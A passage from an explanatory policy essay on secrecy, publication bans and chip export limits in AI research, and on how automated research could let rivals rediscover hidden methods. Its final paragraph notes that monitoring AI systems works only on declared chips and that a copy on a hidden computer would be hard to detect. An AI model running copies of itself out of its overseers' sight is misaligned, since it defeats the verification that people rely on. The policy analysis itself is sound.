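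Uneven participation weakens controls on publication the most, because one uncooperative publisher can defeat them. Limits on chips are more robust, since an outsider that reads a new paper still has to obtain the hardware. Those who consider restrictions futile can reply that China already makes some notable AI chips. A refusal to sell chips would achieve less the longer governments wait.

### AI that can find the idea again

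Automated research could shorten the useful life of a secret because a rival's AI might find the same idea independently. In the timing model, suppose that copying and independent discovery each account for half of the rate. A perfect ban on copying from month one then delays the halfway point from month four to month seven. If AI doubled the rate of independent discovery, the halfway point would come after 2.7 months without the ban and 3.5 months with it, a delay of less than one month.

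There is evidence that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

That result does not show that AI can find important ideas without help. Well-specified tasks have clear goals, whereas a researcher looking for a new method has to decide which of many vague possibilities deserves an expensive test. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people still played an important part in research at the leading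 companies. Scher also notes that outsiders do not know how much a compute shortage limits this research. If the shortage is severe, a company with thousands of AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their proposals.

However, finding an idea again should be easier than finding it the first time. Once a rival has shown that a method works, an AI system has a clearer goal and can test many guesses about the missing details. Automated research could therefore uncover the secret method behind a visible result before it could produce comparable breakthroughs by itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses are consistent with this, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

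Scher argues that most AI research now requires both human experts and chips, but that once AI is good enough at research, only chips will be necessary. Secrecy and publication bans would then lose much of their value, even if imposed before publication, while late restrictions on compute would matter more. Governments would have fewer people to interview and would depend more on finding hidden data centers, which Scher considers the most difficult problem in verification.

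Automation could also make some checks easier to accept, because inspecting everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. This helps only if the system runs on declared chips. A copy on a hidden computer would be much harder to detect than a human research team.
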